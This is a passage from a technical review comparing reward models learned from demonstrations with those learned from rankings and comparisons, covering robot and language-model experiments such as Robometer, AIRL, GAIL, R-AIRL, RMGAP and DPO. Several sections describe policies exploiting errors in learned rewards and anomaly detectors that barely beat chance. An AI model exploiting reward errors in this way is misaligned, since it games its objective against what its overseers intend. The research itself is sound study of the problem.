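Expert demonstrations contain little bad behaviour, such as breaking dishes, whereas a ranked set usually contains a lot. If a reward learned from rankings does better, the reason may be the type of label or the bad behaviour in the data. To separate the two, an experimenter could give both learners the same good and bad trajectories, telling one learner only which trajectories are demonstrations and giving the other a full ranking. The experimenter would then freeze both rewards and train new policies on them. None of the experiments above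 used this design, but some provide relevant evidence.

In a simulation by Palan and colleagues, each question showed several trajectories. Ranking all of them taught the learner more than picking the best one, probably because a ranking gives more labels for the same number of trajectories. Ranking three worked as well as picking the best of five. However, this comparison is between two kinds of ranking and does not involve demonstrations.

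Brown, Ek and Mullins also gave the same good demonstrations to LEOPARD and to a maximum-entropy IRL method. LEOPARD scored higher on HalfCheetah (5,020 against 1,790 for the best version of IRL), Lunar Lander (−34 against −159) and Ant (3,000 against 1,780), but lower on Cliff Walking (580 against 849). A ranking loss may make better use of demonstrations. But LEOPARD also used information about which demonstrations were better than others, penalised abrupt changes in reward and set the reward network's training time automatically, so the ranking loss may not be the cause of its higher scores.

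The results suggest that the effect of bad demonstrations depends on which bad behaviour they show. Replacing half of the good demonstrations with bad ones raised the average return on Cliff Walking, where falling off is an easy mistake, but greatly lowered it on HalfCheetah and Ant. The bad demonstrations came from agents trained to get the lowest possible true return. A beginner is unlikely to act like that, so these demonstrations may have covered states that the learner would never have visited.

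### Robot reward models trained on progress and comparisons

The closest test of the two explanations comes from a reward model for many robots and tasks. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate how much of a task is complete in each frame of a robot video, given an instruction such as "put the marker in the pen holder". They started from Qwen3-VL, a model already trained on images and text, and used over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot. They note that earlier general-purpose reward models learned only from progress labels.

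For a successful demonstration with T frames, the progress label for frame t is t/T. This is simpler than IRL because it needs no model of how the demonstrator chooses actions. A failed attempt has no obvious progress label, because the robot may get close to the goal and then drop the object. Robometer can still learn from failed attempts through a second output that predicts which of two videos shows the task done better. Each comparison pairs a success with a failure, a video of the right task with one of another task, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards. No person has to label these pairs, so they contain none of the human errors described above.

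The comparison output is separate from the progress estimate used as the reward. Comparisons therefore affect the reward indirectly, by changing the network that both outputs share, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss adjusts the reward directly.

To measure the effect of each ingredient, Liang and colleagues trained versions of the model on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, and tested them on successful and failed trajectories from tasks outside the training data. They also trained versions on the full data set and tested them on real videos from six new scenes. Three of the six types of robot or hand in these videos were also new. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the final rewards rank the trajectories perfectly and 0 if they rank them no better than chance.

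| Training | Unseen LIBERO tasks | New real scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels, successes only | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Comparisons added, still successes only | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Failed trajectories added | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| As above, with a smaller network in place of Qwen3-VL | −0.14 | 0.01 |

If there are no ties, the LIBERO scores in the first three rows correspond to about 82%, 87% and 96% of pairs in the right order. Adding comparisons helped even without new recordings, so the advantage does not depend entirely on real failures. The failures made a bigger difference than the comparisons on LIBERO, but a smaller one in the real scenes.

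However, the second row does not isolate the effect of the label. Without failed trajectories, the comparisons had to rely on videos of other tasks and on artificial examples of bad behaviour made by rewinding videos. In a related test, Robometer was trained on the same data set as RoboReward, an earlier model that learns only progress. Robometer scored 0.55 in the real scenes, and the RoboReward model of the same size scored 0.50. The gain is modest, and the two models also differed in how they represented progress and created artificial failures.

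The largest effect is in the last row, where a smaller network with the same two kinds of training could not rank trajectories from unseen tasks at all. Robometer's ability to recognise a new object or follow a new instruction apparently came mostly from Qwen3-VL's earlier training.

Liang and colleagues also ran retraining tests. On two unseen LIBERO tasks, with five runs each, new policies learned fastest with the reward from the version trained with failures. On a physical arm, training on Robometer's reward raised a policy's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object. Robometer cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips, and it may miss kinds of failure that are rare in its training data.

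## Why large action spaces are hard for both methods

A robot's action is a list of numbers, one for each motor. The length of the list, called the *action dimension*, is 7 for many robot arms and 17 for Humanoid, a simulated human-like body that researchers use as a hard test. A robot can set each number to any value within a range, so it rarely repeats an action exactly, whereas a language model picks each word from a fixed vocabulary.

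If a robot has seven joints and each has only ten levels of torque, there are 10⁷, or ten million, possible actions. One hundred 20-step demonstrations contain 2,000 actions, which is 0.02% of the total even if the robot was in the same state every time. One hundred comparisons between pairs of 20-step clips show at most 4,000. The learned reward has to score all the other actions by generalising.

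### A sum over 10¹⁴⁰ sequences

The normalising sum Z in the maximum-entropy loss covers every possible trajectory. With ten million actions at each of 20 steps, there are (10⁷)²⁰ = 10¹⁴⁰ action sequences, and under deterministic dynamics each one produces its own trajectory.

Early maximum-entropy methods avoided listing trajectories by using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last step and stores one subtotal per state. This is feasible for a road network. But seven joint angles and seven joint speeds at ten levels each already make 10¹⁴ states, or 10²¹ combinations of state and action. Finn and colleagues describe Z as the main computational challenge of the approach, and their method, guided cost learning, estimates it from samples:

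$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{\exp(G_\theta(\tau_j))}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

Here τ₁ to τ_M are trajectories that a policy produced, and q(τ) is the probability that it produces τ. Dividing by q stops the policy's most frequent trajectories from counting too much. The estimate is right on average if the policy has some chance of producing every trajectory, but a poor q makes it extremely noisy. The best q is proportional to exp(G_θ(τ)), because every term then equals Z and a single sample is enough. Finn and colleagues note that this q would also be the distribution of the demonstrations if the learned reward were correct.

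Nobody can sample from that distribution directly, so guided cost learning trains a policy to approximate it. In each round, the robot collects a few trajectories with the current policy, the program updates the reward using all the trajectories so far, and the policy then trains on the new reward. On a physical PR2 robot, this method placed the dish correctly in every trial and poured almonds into a cup with 84.7% success. An earlier method that draws its samples from a fixed distribution had 0% success at placing the dish and 10% at pouring. In simulation, more samples generally did not help the earlier methods, because they all came from the same distribution.

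Small mismatches between the policy and the ideal sampler compound across joints and steps. If the probability of each joint's torque is off by a factor of 1.1, always in the same direction, the weight of one seven-joint action is off by a factor of 1.1⁷, or about 1.9. The weight of a 20-step trajectory is off by a factor of 1.1¹⁴⁰, or about 620,000, so a few trajectories can dominate the estimate.

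Adversarial methods such as AIRL reduce this noise by working with single state-action pairs. Fu and colleagues show that training AIRL's discriminator follows the same gradient as a sampled version of the maximum-entropy loss, provided the policy is optimal for the current reward. With the same number of samples, AIRL scored 1,840 on HalfCheetah and 1,239 on Ant, while the older method, which classifies whole trajectories, scored −671 and 461.

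### Actions that the policy never tries

As Szot and colleagues point out, a sampled estimate of Z depends on the current policy. Trajectories that the policy never produces do not contribute to the loss.

In the toy case with three trajectories, all with a return of 0, the demonstrator lowers the dish gently, and the exact loss reduces the returns of both alternatives, dropping the dish and pushing it sideways. If the loss is instead estimated from samples of a policy that has only ever lowered or dropped dishes, the gradient raises the return of lowering by ½, reduces that of dropping by ½ and has no term for the sideways push. As in the comparison loss, the return of the sideways push then changes only if the network generalizes to it from one of the others. Sampling therefore removes much of the theoretical advantage of demonstrations, which is that every rejected alternative counts as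 evidence.

A policy training on the reward tends to move towards overrated actions, and once it tries them, the loss lowers their reward. If the policy never tries them, the error remains. When the reward is too high only if all seven torques are in the top tenth of their ranges, a uniformly random action has a one-in-ten-million chance of revealing the error. A later policy, with more training or a different start, may find it after the reward is frozen.

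In the pouring task, the policy trained alongside the reward succeeded 84.7% of the time. When Finn and colleagues trained a new policy on the learned reward for new cup positions, success fell to 34%. They attribute the drop to a reward that is accurate only near the sampled trajectories. On the easier dish task, however, new policies succeeded every time.

Training can fail if the samples leave out the demonstrations. Raising the demonstrations' returns then always lowers the loss, because no term in the estimated sum offsets the increase. Finn and colleagues found that with small batches of samples, the loss often fell without limit unless they added demonstrations to the batch. For a similar reason, Fu and colleagues derive AIRL with half of the samples drawn from the policy and half from a rough model of the demonstrator.

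The opposite error is to treat every unseen action as bad. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), Ho and Ermon note that a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs in a large environment. A learner that matched the data exactly would avoid all of these pairs just because they are missing from the demonstrations. For example, it might accept a torque of 3.1 and reject one of 3.2. A neural network that gives similar scores to similar actions avoids this problem, but its scores for unseen actions then depend on which actions it treats as similar.

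### What one answer can reveal

The Bradley-Terry loss involves only the two clips in each comparison, so the number of possible trajectories does not matter. But each comparison provides little information, at most one bit when there are two possible answers and log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, when ties are allowed. A demonstration records a choice at every step. Choosing one of ten million actions can carry up to log₂ 10⁷, or about 23 bits, so a 20-step demonstration can carry up to about 465 bits, as many as 465 two-way comparisons.

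Most of those bits carry no information about the reward. In a smooth movement, each action is largely predictable from the previous one, and a shaky hand adds variation unrelated to what the person wants. People also struggle to steer arms with many joints, but extra joints need not make two clips harder to compare. The practical advantage of a demonstration is therefore much smaller than 465 to 1.

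Comparisons can also repeat information. Tien and colleagues' 52,326 labels all followed from a single ranking of 324 trajectories. There are 324! possible rankings, so the labels together carried at most log₂ 324!, or about 2,240 bits, which is about one bit for every 23 comparisons.

A well-chosen question yields closer to one bit of information, but the program has to search for it among possible action sequences, which is also harder with more action dimensions. Palan and colleagues warn that in a complex control space the search can settle on a pair that is better than all similar pairs even though neither trajectory is informative. Their method, DemPref, therefore includes the original demonstration as a third option alongside the two new trajectories. If the person picks a new trajectory, it replaces the demonstration in the next question, so every question contains at least one reasonable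 option.

### Why removing 99% may change little

Ruling out nearly all candidate rewards can leave each weight almost as uncertain as before. Suppose the candidates fill a region with k dimensions, and the data shrink it evenly in every direction. If a fraction v of the volume remains, the width of the region is

$$v^{1/k}$$

times the original width. With 1% of the volume left, the width is 10% of the original in 2 dimensions, 63% in 10 and 99.5% in 1,000. Seven answers that each halve the volume are enough to remove 99% in all three cases, but halving the width takes k answers. The same geometry applies to demonstrations, although each one can remove more volume.

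The dimension k is the number of features in the reward, which may be unrelated to the number of joints. If the reward depends on the hand's height, its distance from a goal and its distance from an obstacle, k is 3 whether the arm has 7 joints or 17. When the reward depends on actions, k can grow with the number of joints. A separate effort weight for each joint adds 7 features for a seven-joint arm and 17 for Humanoid. Weights for the square of each torque and the product of each pair of torques add 28 features for the arm and 153 for Humanoid.

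A neural network has no fixed list of features, but each extra input could be a false cue, as the joint actions were in Itch Scratching.

### Scoring states instead of actions

A reward that depends only on the state scores an action by the state it leads to. It can therefore score an unseen action without extrapolating if the action leads to a familiar state, but not if it leads to an unfamiliar one, as when the robot lets go of a plate for the first time.

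A state-only reward still cannot penalise wasted effort that leaves the state unchanged. Once a dish is in its slot, the robot can press on it lightly or hard without changing any position or speed. Unless the state includes force, the reward scores the two actions equally, although pressing hard wastes energy and may crack the dish. It can penalise excessive speed if the state includes speed. This matters for the dish task because when Finn and colleagues wrote a reward for it by hand, the robot moved too fast and cracked a plate.

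Their own method is a compromise. It learns a cost that depends on the state x and adds a fixed penalty for the torques u:

$$c(x,u) = \lVert A\,y(x) + b\rVert^2 + w_u \lVert u\rVert^2,$$

where y(x) is the output of a neural network, A and b are learned parameters, and the designer sets w_u. The torque penalty behaves sensibly for unseen actions because it always grows with effort. However, w_u is the designer's guess, and the demonstrations cannot correct it.

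The performance lost by using a state-only reward depends on the task. In Fu and colleagues' imitation tests, a state-only reward halved AIRL's score on HalfCheetah but lowered it by only 12% on Ant and 2% on Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot. This may be because the true rewards penalise effort to different degrees, but the tests do not isolate the cause. The policies also stayed in their training environment, where shaping is harmless, so the tests show the drawback of state-only rewards without their main benefit.

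Another option is to compress the actions before scoring them. In *Latent Policies for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Karnwal and Atanasov (2022) trained an encoder that turns an action, given the state, into a code of four numbers, and a decoder that turns the code back into an action. They then ran GAIL on these codes. The policy outputs a code, the discriminator scores it, and the decoder turns it into torques. The encoder and decoder first learned from expert demonstrations only, so the policy rarely produces torques unlike the expert's, and the discriminator rarely scores them.

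However, the discriminator cannot distinguish two actions with the same code, and a new task may require actions that the expert never used. A new decoder can help when only the robot's body changes. Wang and colleagues trained a policy to open a door with one robot arm, then gave it a decoder trained on 64 demonstrations from a different arm. Its average return on the new arm was 736, compared with 33 for the policy copied directly and 863 for an expert. They did not test whether the reward would also transfer.

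### Bodies with more joints

At ten levels per joint, Humanoid has 10¹⁷ possible actions, a hundred trillion times as many as the one-legged Hopper. If difficulty grew in proportion to the number of actions, learning to control Humanoid would be infeasible. The table shows GAIL's results on each body with the fewest demonstrations Ho and Ermon tried, each about 50 steps long.

| Body | Action dimension | State dimension | Demonstrations | GAIL's return | Expert's return | Training steps |
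|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3 | 11 | 4 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
| HalfCheetah | 6 | 17 | 4 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Ant | 8 | 111 | 4 | 3,187 | 4,228 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 17 | 376 | 80 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |

GAIL matched the expert on Humanoid with 80 demonstrations, 20 times as many as on Hopper, and three times as much training. Behavioural cloning scored only 1,397 from the same 80 demonstrations. The researchers chose these amounts in advance, so they are not the minimum each body requires. The state dimension also rises with the action dimension, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a larger action space.

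Other work on humanoids used more training. *Learning human behaviors from motion capture by adversarial imitation* (2017) used 100,000 samples per iteration for up to 3,000 iterations, or up to 300 million samples in total, although the policies often seemed to stop improving earlier.

Wang and colleagues came closest to varying only the number of action dimensions. With 64 demonstrations and three runs per method, GAIL failed to match the Humanoid expert in the original 17 dimensions but matched it when actions were compressed to four. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have six dimensions, compression gave no clear advantage, and one version of it fell short of the expert on HalfCheetah. Compression also confined the policy to expert-like actions, so the lower dimension may not be the only reason for the improvement on Humanoid. Ho and Ermon succeeded on Humanoid with GAIL, so 17 dimensions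 alone do not make it fail. The two groups used different reinforcement learning algorithms, and Wang and colleagues used no extra regularisation of the discriminator.

All of these are imitation results. They do not show whether a new policy could learn from the final reward, and GAIL's reward is often useless for that. Fu and colleagues and Luo and colleagues did test this kind of retraining, but the largest body they used was the ant, which has an eight-dimensional action space.

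The evidence on rankings is more limited. Hejna and Sadigh (2023) write in *Inverse Preference Learning* that a learned reward needs good coverage of both states and actions, which usually takes thousands of labelled comparisons, but they do not break this figure down by action dimension. Christiano and colleagues taught a one-legged robot to backflip with 900 comparisons, while Tien and colleagues' robots failed with over 50,000, so the task and the variety of the clips evidently matter a lot.

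Hejna and Sadigh also note that a reward learned from comparisons alone can change sharply when an action changes slightly. Their method fits the long-term value of actions without a separate reward network, and penalises large rewards implied by those values to make such jumps less likely.

Brown and colleagues' T-REX did much worse on the ant than on Hopper. Its rewards don't depend on actions, so the ant's larger action space cannot have made the reward function itself more complex. The difference must come from the larger state, the narrow range of the data or the harder search for a policy.

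None of these experiments varies the action dimension for both demonstrations and rankings on the same task, so they cannot show which method large action spaces affect more. A direct test would lock some of one arm's joints and keep the task the same.

### More ways to exploit a wrong reward

A larger action space also gives a policy more opportunities to exploit errors in its reward, whichever kind of data the reward came from. Suppose N actions are equally good, and the learned reward scores them with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The policy picks the action with the highest score, which the reward overrates on average by at most

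$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This limit rises from 2.1σ for ten actions to 5.7σ for ten million. A neural network makes similar errors on similar actions, so the real increase is probably smaller.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested finer actions in a traffic simulator where an agent sets the acceleration of some of the cars. They wrote a true reward and a flawed substitute by hand, trained the agent on the substitute, and rounded each acceleration to a multiple of a step size that they varied. With the size of the policy network fixed, smaller steps gave the agent more precise control but lowered the true reward, while the substitute reward stayed roughly constant.

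This is indirect evidence, because errors in learned rewards may differ from errors that researchers build in. Pan and colleagues also varied only the precision of each acceleration, not the number of action dimensions. Still, the flawed rewards were not obviously bad, since in most of the tasks the substitute and the true reward were positively correlated, even on the trained policies' behaviour.

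Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing each policy's actions with those of a trusted policy in the same states. They measured how often a detector gave a bad policy a higher anomaly score than an acceptable one. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time, and each of their three detectors did it less than 60% of the time on at least one task.

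## Evidence from language models

A language model writes text one *token* at a time, usually a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, so a complete answer is a trajectory. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are (10⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, compared with 10¹⁴⁰ action sequences for the seven-jointed robot arm. A data set of 100,000 comparisons contains at most 200,000 answers. Almost every answer the model writes is therefore absent from the reward function's training data, even if the prompt is in it.

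### What makes text manageable

Text is easier than robotics in one respect, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text, and this rule is known exactly. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the environment as a deterministic tree. Each action has only one outcome, so a learned reward cannot shift value between outcomes, and the rule for adding tokens is the same in training and in use. If the model talks with users or runs programs, the users' replies and the programs' outputs become part of the dynamics. A learned reward can then shift value between outcomes, and the dynamics can differ between training and use.

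Developers usually assign a single score r(x, y) to a complete answer y to a prompt x, and people compare two answers to the same prompt. The scores are still ambiguous, because adding any number c(x) to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The ambiguity does not matter when the model chooses between answers to one prompt, but a score of 3 for a poem and 2 for a proof does not mean that the poem is better. Fixing the score of one reference answer for each prompt removes the ambiguity.

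The learner relates unseen answers to seen ones mainly through a pretrained network. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has already learned to predict text, and developers replace its last layer with one that outputs a score:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y).$$

Here h(x, y) is a list of several thousand numbers that the network computes from the whole text, and w contains the weights of the new layer. If two answers have similar meanings and the network gives them similar values of h, training on a comparison that involves one of them also changes the score of the other. Pretraining can teach the network to give similar answers similar values of h because it covers far more text than any set of human judgements. Llama 3, for example, was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. The robot reward model Robometer depended on its pretrained network in the same way.

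For language models, "unseen" can mean a new answer to a familiar prompt, a new prompt, a new person's preferences, or the unusual answers a model finds by optimising its reward. Experiments usually test only one or two of these.

### Learning a reward from example answers

Developers usually begin by training a model to copy expert answers, which means raising the probability of each token that the expert wrote. They call this supervised fine-tuning, and it is a form of behavioural cloning. IRL uses the same answers to infer a reward. It assumes that the expert's answers come from the policy

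$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)}{Z(x)},$$

where π_ref is the model before this training, β sets how closely the policy stays to it, and Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible answers. This is the maximum-entropy model of a demonstrator, except that the original model makes some answers more likely than others from the start. The gradient of an expert answer's log-probability is

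$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\nabla r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_r}\bigl[\nabla r(x,y')\bigr]\Bigr).$$

As in guided cost learning, the program samples from the current policy instead of adding up all 10⁵⁰⁰ terms. In each round it samples an answer to each prompt, updates the reward so that the expert's answer scores higher than the sampled one, and trains the model on the new reward.

Zeng and colleagues point out that this closely resembles learning from comparisons. Many implementations use the Bradley-Terry loss, with the expert's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. But no person has judged these pairs, which can cause two problems. As the model improves, some of its answers will be as good as the expert's, and the loss will still treat them as worse. The reward may also come to depend on who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. For example, if the experts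 write short answers and the model writes long ones, a reward for brevity separates them perfectly.

*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how IRL differs from copying. A model gives three answers equal probability, and the expert data contain only the third. Copying moves all the probability to that answer. If rewards can range only from 0 to 2β, IRL gives it about 79% and leaves about 11% for each of the others. The model therefore keeps some of the probability it gave to answers outside the data.

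The researchers tested the idea with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and a 1-billion-parameter reward model from Pythia, a family of small open models. They trained on only the preferred answers from Anthropic-HH, a public set of comparisons between assistants' answers. On test prompts, the policy trained by copying gave higher probability to the rejected answers than to the preferred ones. The policies trained by IRL gave higher probability to the preferred answers, although their training data included no rejected answers.

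This suggests that a model's own outputs can stand in for bad answers, but it tests the policies, not the reward function. Li and colleagues also reported that answers from IRL scored higher than answers from copying on a separate reward model trained on comparisons. They had used that same model to choose the 10,000 training examples, so it was not an independent measure.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a larger model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning, on 50,000 example conversations. This version of their method infers the reward from the policy's own probabilities instead of using a separate reward network. The average score on six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness rose from 59.48 to 61.03, although the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 58.86 to 57.72. SPIN, an earlier method that also contrasts expert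 answers with a model's own, averaged 61.02. Li and colleagues show that SPIN is a special case of their method, so similar scores are expected. Their other three schedules for sampling new answers gave averages between 59.85 and 60.71.

None of these experiments includes a reward trained on comparisons as a baseline. Anthropic-HH would have allowed such a baseline, because it also contains the rejected answers. One reward could be trained on preferred answers paired with the model's own answers, and another on the same preferred answers paired with the rejected ones.

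### Reasoning rewards from expert solutions

Later work applied IRL to problems with worked solutions. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapted adversarial IRL (AIRL) to language models. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic network to estimate, token by token, whether a solution is good, then converts this estimate into a reward as AIRL does.

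A critic trained only to distinguish expert solutions from the model's own would learn to recognise the expert's style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore count a solution from the model as good if its final answer matches the expert's, and as bad otherwise. They also insert errors into expert solutions and count the altered solutions as bad, so the good and bad groups each contain both styles. These additions go beyond ordinary IRL. When the expert's answer is right and has a standard form, matching it is nearly the same as checking correctness, but essays and conversations can't be checked this way.

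The experiments used three language models, each with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and three data sets: GSM8K (school mathematics with human-written solutions), MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects with model-written solutions) and MedReason (clinical questions with model-written solutions that doctors checked). The table gives the percentage of held-out questions that each model answered correctly in one attempt. The first figure is for the model trained to copy the solutions, and the second is for the model trained on a learned reward that scores only the last token.

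| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 / 85.8 | 48.1 / 48.5 | 65.4 / 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 / 80.6 | 47.2 / 43.3 | 79.5 / 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 / 90.4 | 53.9 / 55.6 | 67.4 / 68.9 |

The learned reward did better in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains on GSM8K clearly exceed the statistical uncertainty of about two points in each figure. Even those gains may partly reflect harm from copying. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives a GSM8K score of 91.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model before any of this training. Test conditions differ, but copying short human solutions apparently made the model worse, and the learned reward did less damage.

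Rewarding every token was less reliable and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K to 38.4%. In some runs, the learned reward kept rising but the share of correct answers did not, so the policy was exploiting errors in the critic even though the critic was still being trained.

Fanconi and colleagues also used the learned rewards to choose between answers. The model wrote 16 solutions to each question, and they selected the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of the 27 combinations of model, data set and reward spacing. The largest gain, 17.4 percentage points, was for the policy that had fallen to 38.4%. Most of the other gains were below six points.

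The most relevant test for unseen states applied rewards to tasks they had not been trained on. Rewards built on Llama and Qwen3 scored solutions written by Qwen2.5, sometimes from a different data set, and all 18 combinations beat a random choice. A reward learned from clinical questions improved the choice between solutions to mathematics problems by 12.1 or 13.0 points, depending on the model, as much as a reward learned from mathematics did. The clinical reward had evidently captured something about sound reasoning, or the signs of it, that applied in both subjects. However, choosing from 16 ordinary solutions optimizes only weakly against the reward. The researchers did not train a new policy on a frozen reward from another data set, so it is unclear whether these rewards would pass a retraining test on a new subject.

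In a further experiment, they changed one number or operator in a correct GSM8K solution and checked where the reward fell most sharply. For the Llama-based reward with a score for every token, the sharpest fall was within one token of the change 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. This is better evidence than their highest headline figure, 86.1% within seven tokens, because a random guess would have scored 56% on that measure. They had already trained the critic on expert solutions with inserted errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to find.

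*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) takes a similar approach without a program that checks answers. It trains a policy to write expert-like answers and a critic to distinguish them from the expert's, and both reason in text before they respond. The method is meant for tasks where expert answers exist but a test for correctness is hard to write.

These experiments compare IRL mainly with copying. Zeng and colleagues report that models trained only by copying usually do worse than models trained further with a reward learned from comparisons. But the second group gets both more data and a different kind of training, so this result does not show that comparisons produce a better reward than demonstrations. They also note that expert answers usually cost more to collect than comparisons, so anyone designing a fair test would have to decide whether to match the two by number or by cost.

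### New prompts

Several groups have built tests for reward models, which give more direct evidence of how rewards trained on comparisons handle unfamiliar material. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses prompts from real users that had not appeared in other common tests. For most prompts, a reward model must score one good answer above three worse ones. The subjects include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Existing reward models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench, whose prompts came largely from older tests. The new test is also harder in other ways, with four answers instead of two, so the drop does not measure the effect of new prompts alone.

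Malik and colleagues then compared the scores with how well the reward models worked in practice. The scores predicted fairly well which models would be good at choosing the best of several answers. They predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well. A high-scoring reward model could still produce a weak policy, particularly if the reward model and the policy came from different base models. Tien and colleagues' robot tasks showed the same gap between held-out accuracy and the retraining test, but it was milder here.

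### New preferences

People also want different things from an answer to the same question. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models account for these differences. For each of 1,097 questions, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each making one of the answers the best choice. For the question of what "armed robbery" means, for example, one prompt asked for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suited to a safety workshop for teenagers.

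The main measure is *best-of-N accuracy*, the share of prompts for which the reward model gives the right answer the highest score out of N, here four:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\Bigl[r(x_i, y_i^{\text{right}}) > \max_{j=1,2,3} r(x_i, y_{i,j}^{\text{wrong}})\Bigr].$$

M is the number of prompts, and the term in the sum is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Random scoring gets 25%. A reward model that ignores the requested style also gets 25%, because it ranks the same answer first for all four prompts and is right for one of them. It would get 50% on simple pairs.

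The best of the 24 systems, the general language model Qwen3-235B, reached 49.27% when Zhou and Li prompted it to rank the four answers. The best model trained on comparisons, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is far smaller but reached 49.16%, and its accuracy on pairs was 69.97%. Reward models therefore do respond to the requested style, but even the best ones put a wrong answer first about half the time.

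Zhou and Li also worded each prompt in three ways. The Skywork model ranked all four answers in the same order across all three wordings in 58% of cases, and the prompted Qwen3 did so in only 16%. Rewording a prompt without changing the request produces a state very close to a familiar one, so these failures are a worse sign than the errors about style.

RMGAP tests unseen preferences more than unseen states. The answers are fluent text on ordinary subjects, similar to what reward models are trained on, and Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct in every version. Only the kind of answer the reader wants changes. A low score may therefore result from training data that reflected a single standard of quality, such as a preference for detailed answers, rather than from the network's inability to interpret the text. The prompts and answers are also synthetic, and Zhou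 and Li did not train policies on the rewards.

A reward model could also learn a new person's preferences from a few of their earlier choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, analyse a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It sees a person's past comparisons and predicts the next one without any further training. They assume that everyone's reward is linear in the same features, with different weights θ. If z is +1 or −1 depending on the person's choice and x is the difference between the two answers' features, the network sees only the average of zx. With unlimited choices, this becomes

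$$\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_x\bigl[\tanh\bigl(\tfrac12\, x \cdot \theta\bigr)\,x\bigr].$$

The network then applies a fixed linear rule to μ to estimate θ. But μ is not linear in θ, because choices become nearly certain when preferences are strong. Suppose most comparisons vary one feature at a time by one unit. A weight of 1 produces an average choice of 0.46, a weight of 2 produces 0.76, and a weight of 4 produces 0.96. A rule that is right for a weight of 1 multiplies by 2.16, so it estimates weights of 2 and 4 as 1.6 and 2.1. A person whose weights on accuracy and brevity are 4 and 2 would give up 1.5 units of brevity for one of accuracy, because the gain of 4 exceeds the loss of 3. The network predicts that they would refuse, because it estimates a gain of 2.1 and a loss of 2.5.

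Sun and colleagues prove that adaptation from binary choices is impossible for a single layer with a linear rule. The paper describes this limit as fundamental, even for expressive networks, but the proof does not cover those. If the comparisons vary every feature, different weights give different values of μ, so a network that can represent the inverse function is not subject to the same limit. Sun and colleagues propose recording how long people take to answer, since quick answers tend to indicate strong preferences, and report that this makes correct adaptation possible in the simplified model.

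### Rewards implicit in a policy

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023, starts from the formula for π_r and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry loss compares two of them. The program can therefore train the policy π directly on comparisons. After training, the first term can score any answer, so every DPO policy is also an *implicit* reward model.

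An example in Zeng and colleagues' tutorial shows how DPO can go wrong. The original model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and never gives a third. A person prefers the first answer to the second, and the data contain nothing about the third. The DPO loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer has zero probability, even if some of its probability has moved to the third. Reinforcement learning with an explicit reward and a penalty for leaving the original model would put all the probability on the first. The explicit reward has no more information about the third answer than DPO does, so the protection comes from the penalty, which is infinite if the new model gives any answer that the original never gives.

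Implicit rewards also seem to generalise worse when developers use them only to score answers. In RMGAP, Zhou and Li compared two versions of Tulu 3 built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The explicit reward model chose the right answer in 62.7% of pairs. The DPO version did so in 55.4%, not far above the 50% that a model would get by ignoring the requested style. The versions may differ in more than reward type, so this comparison does not isolate the cause.

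In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the difference between explicit and implicit rewards by training both from the same language models with the same comparisons and loss. The implicit rewards relied more on the particular tokens in an answer. They did worse than the explicit ones on new answers from the training source and on paraphrased or translated answers. When the subject changed, for example from general conversation to mathematics or code, the implicit rewards did about as well or better.

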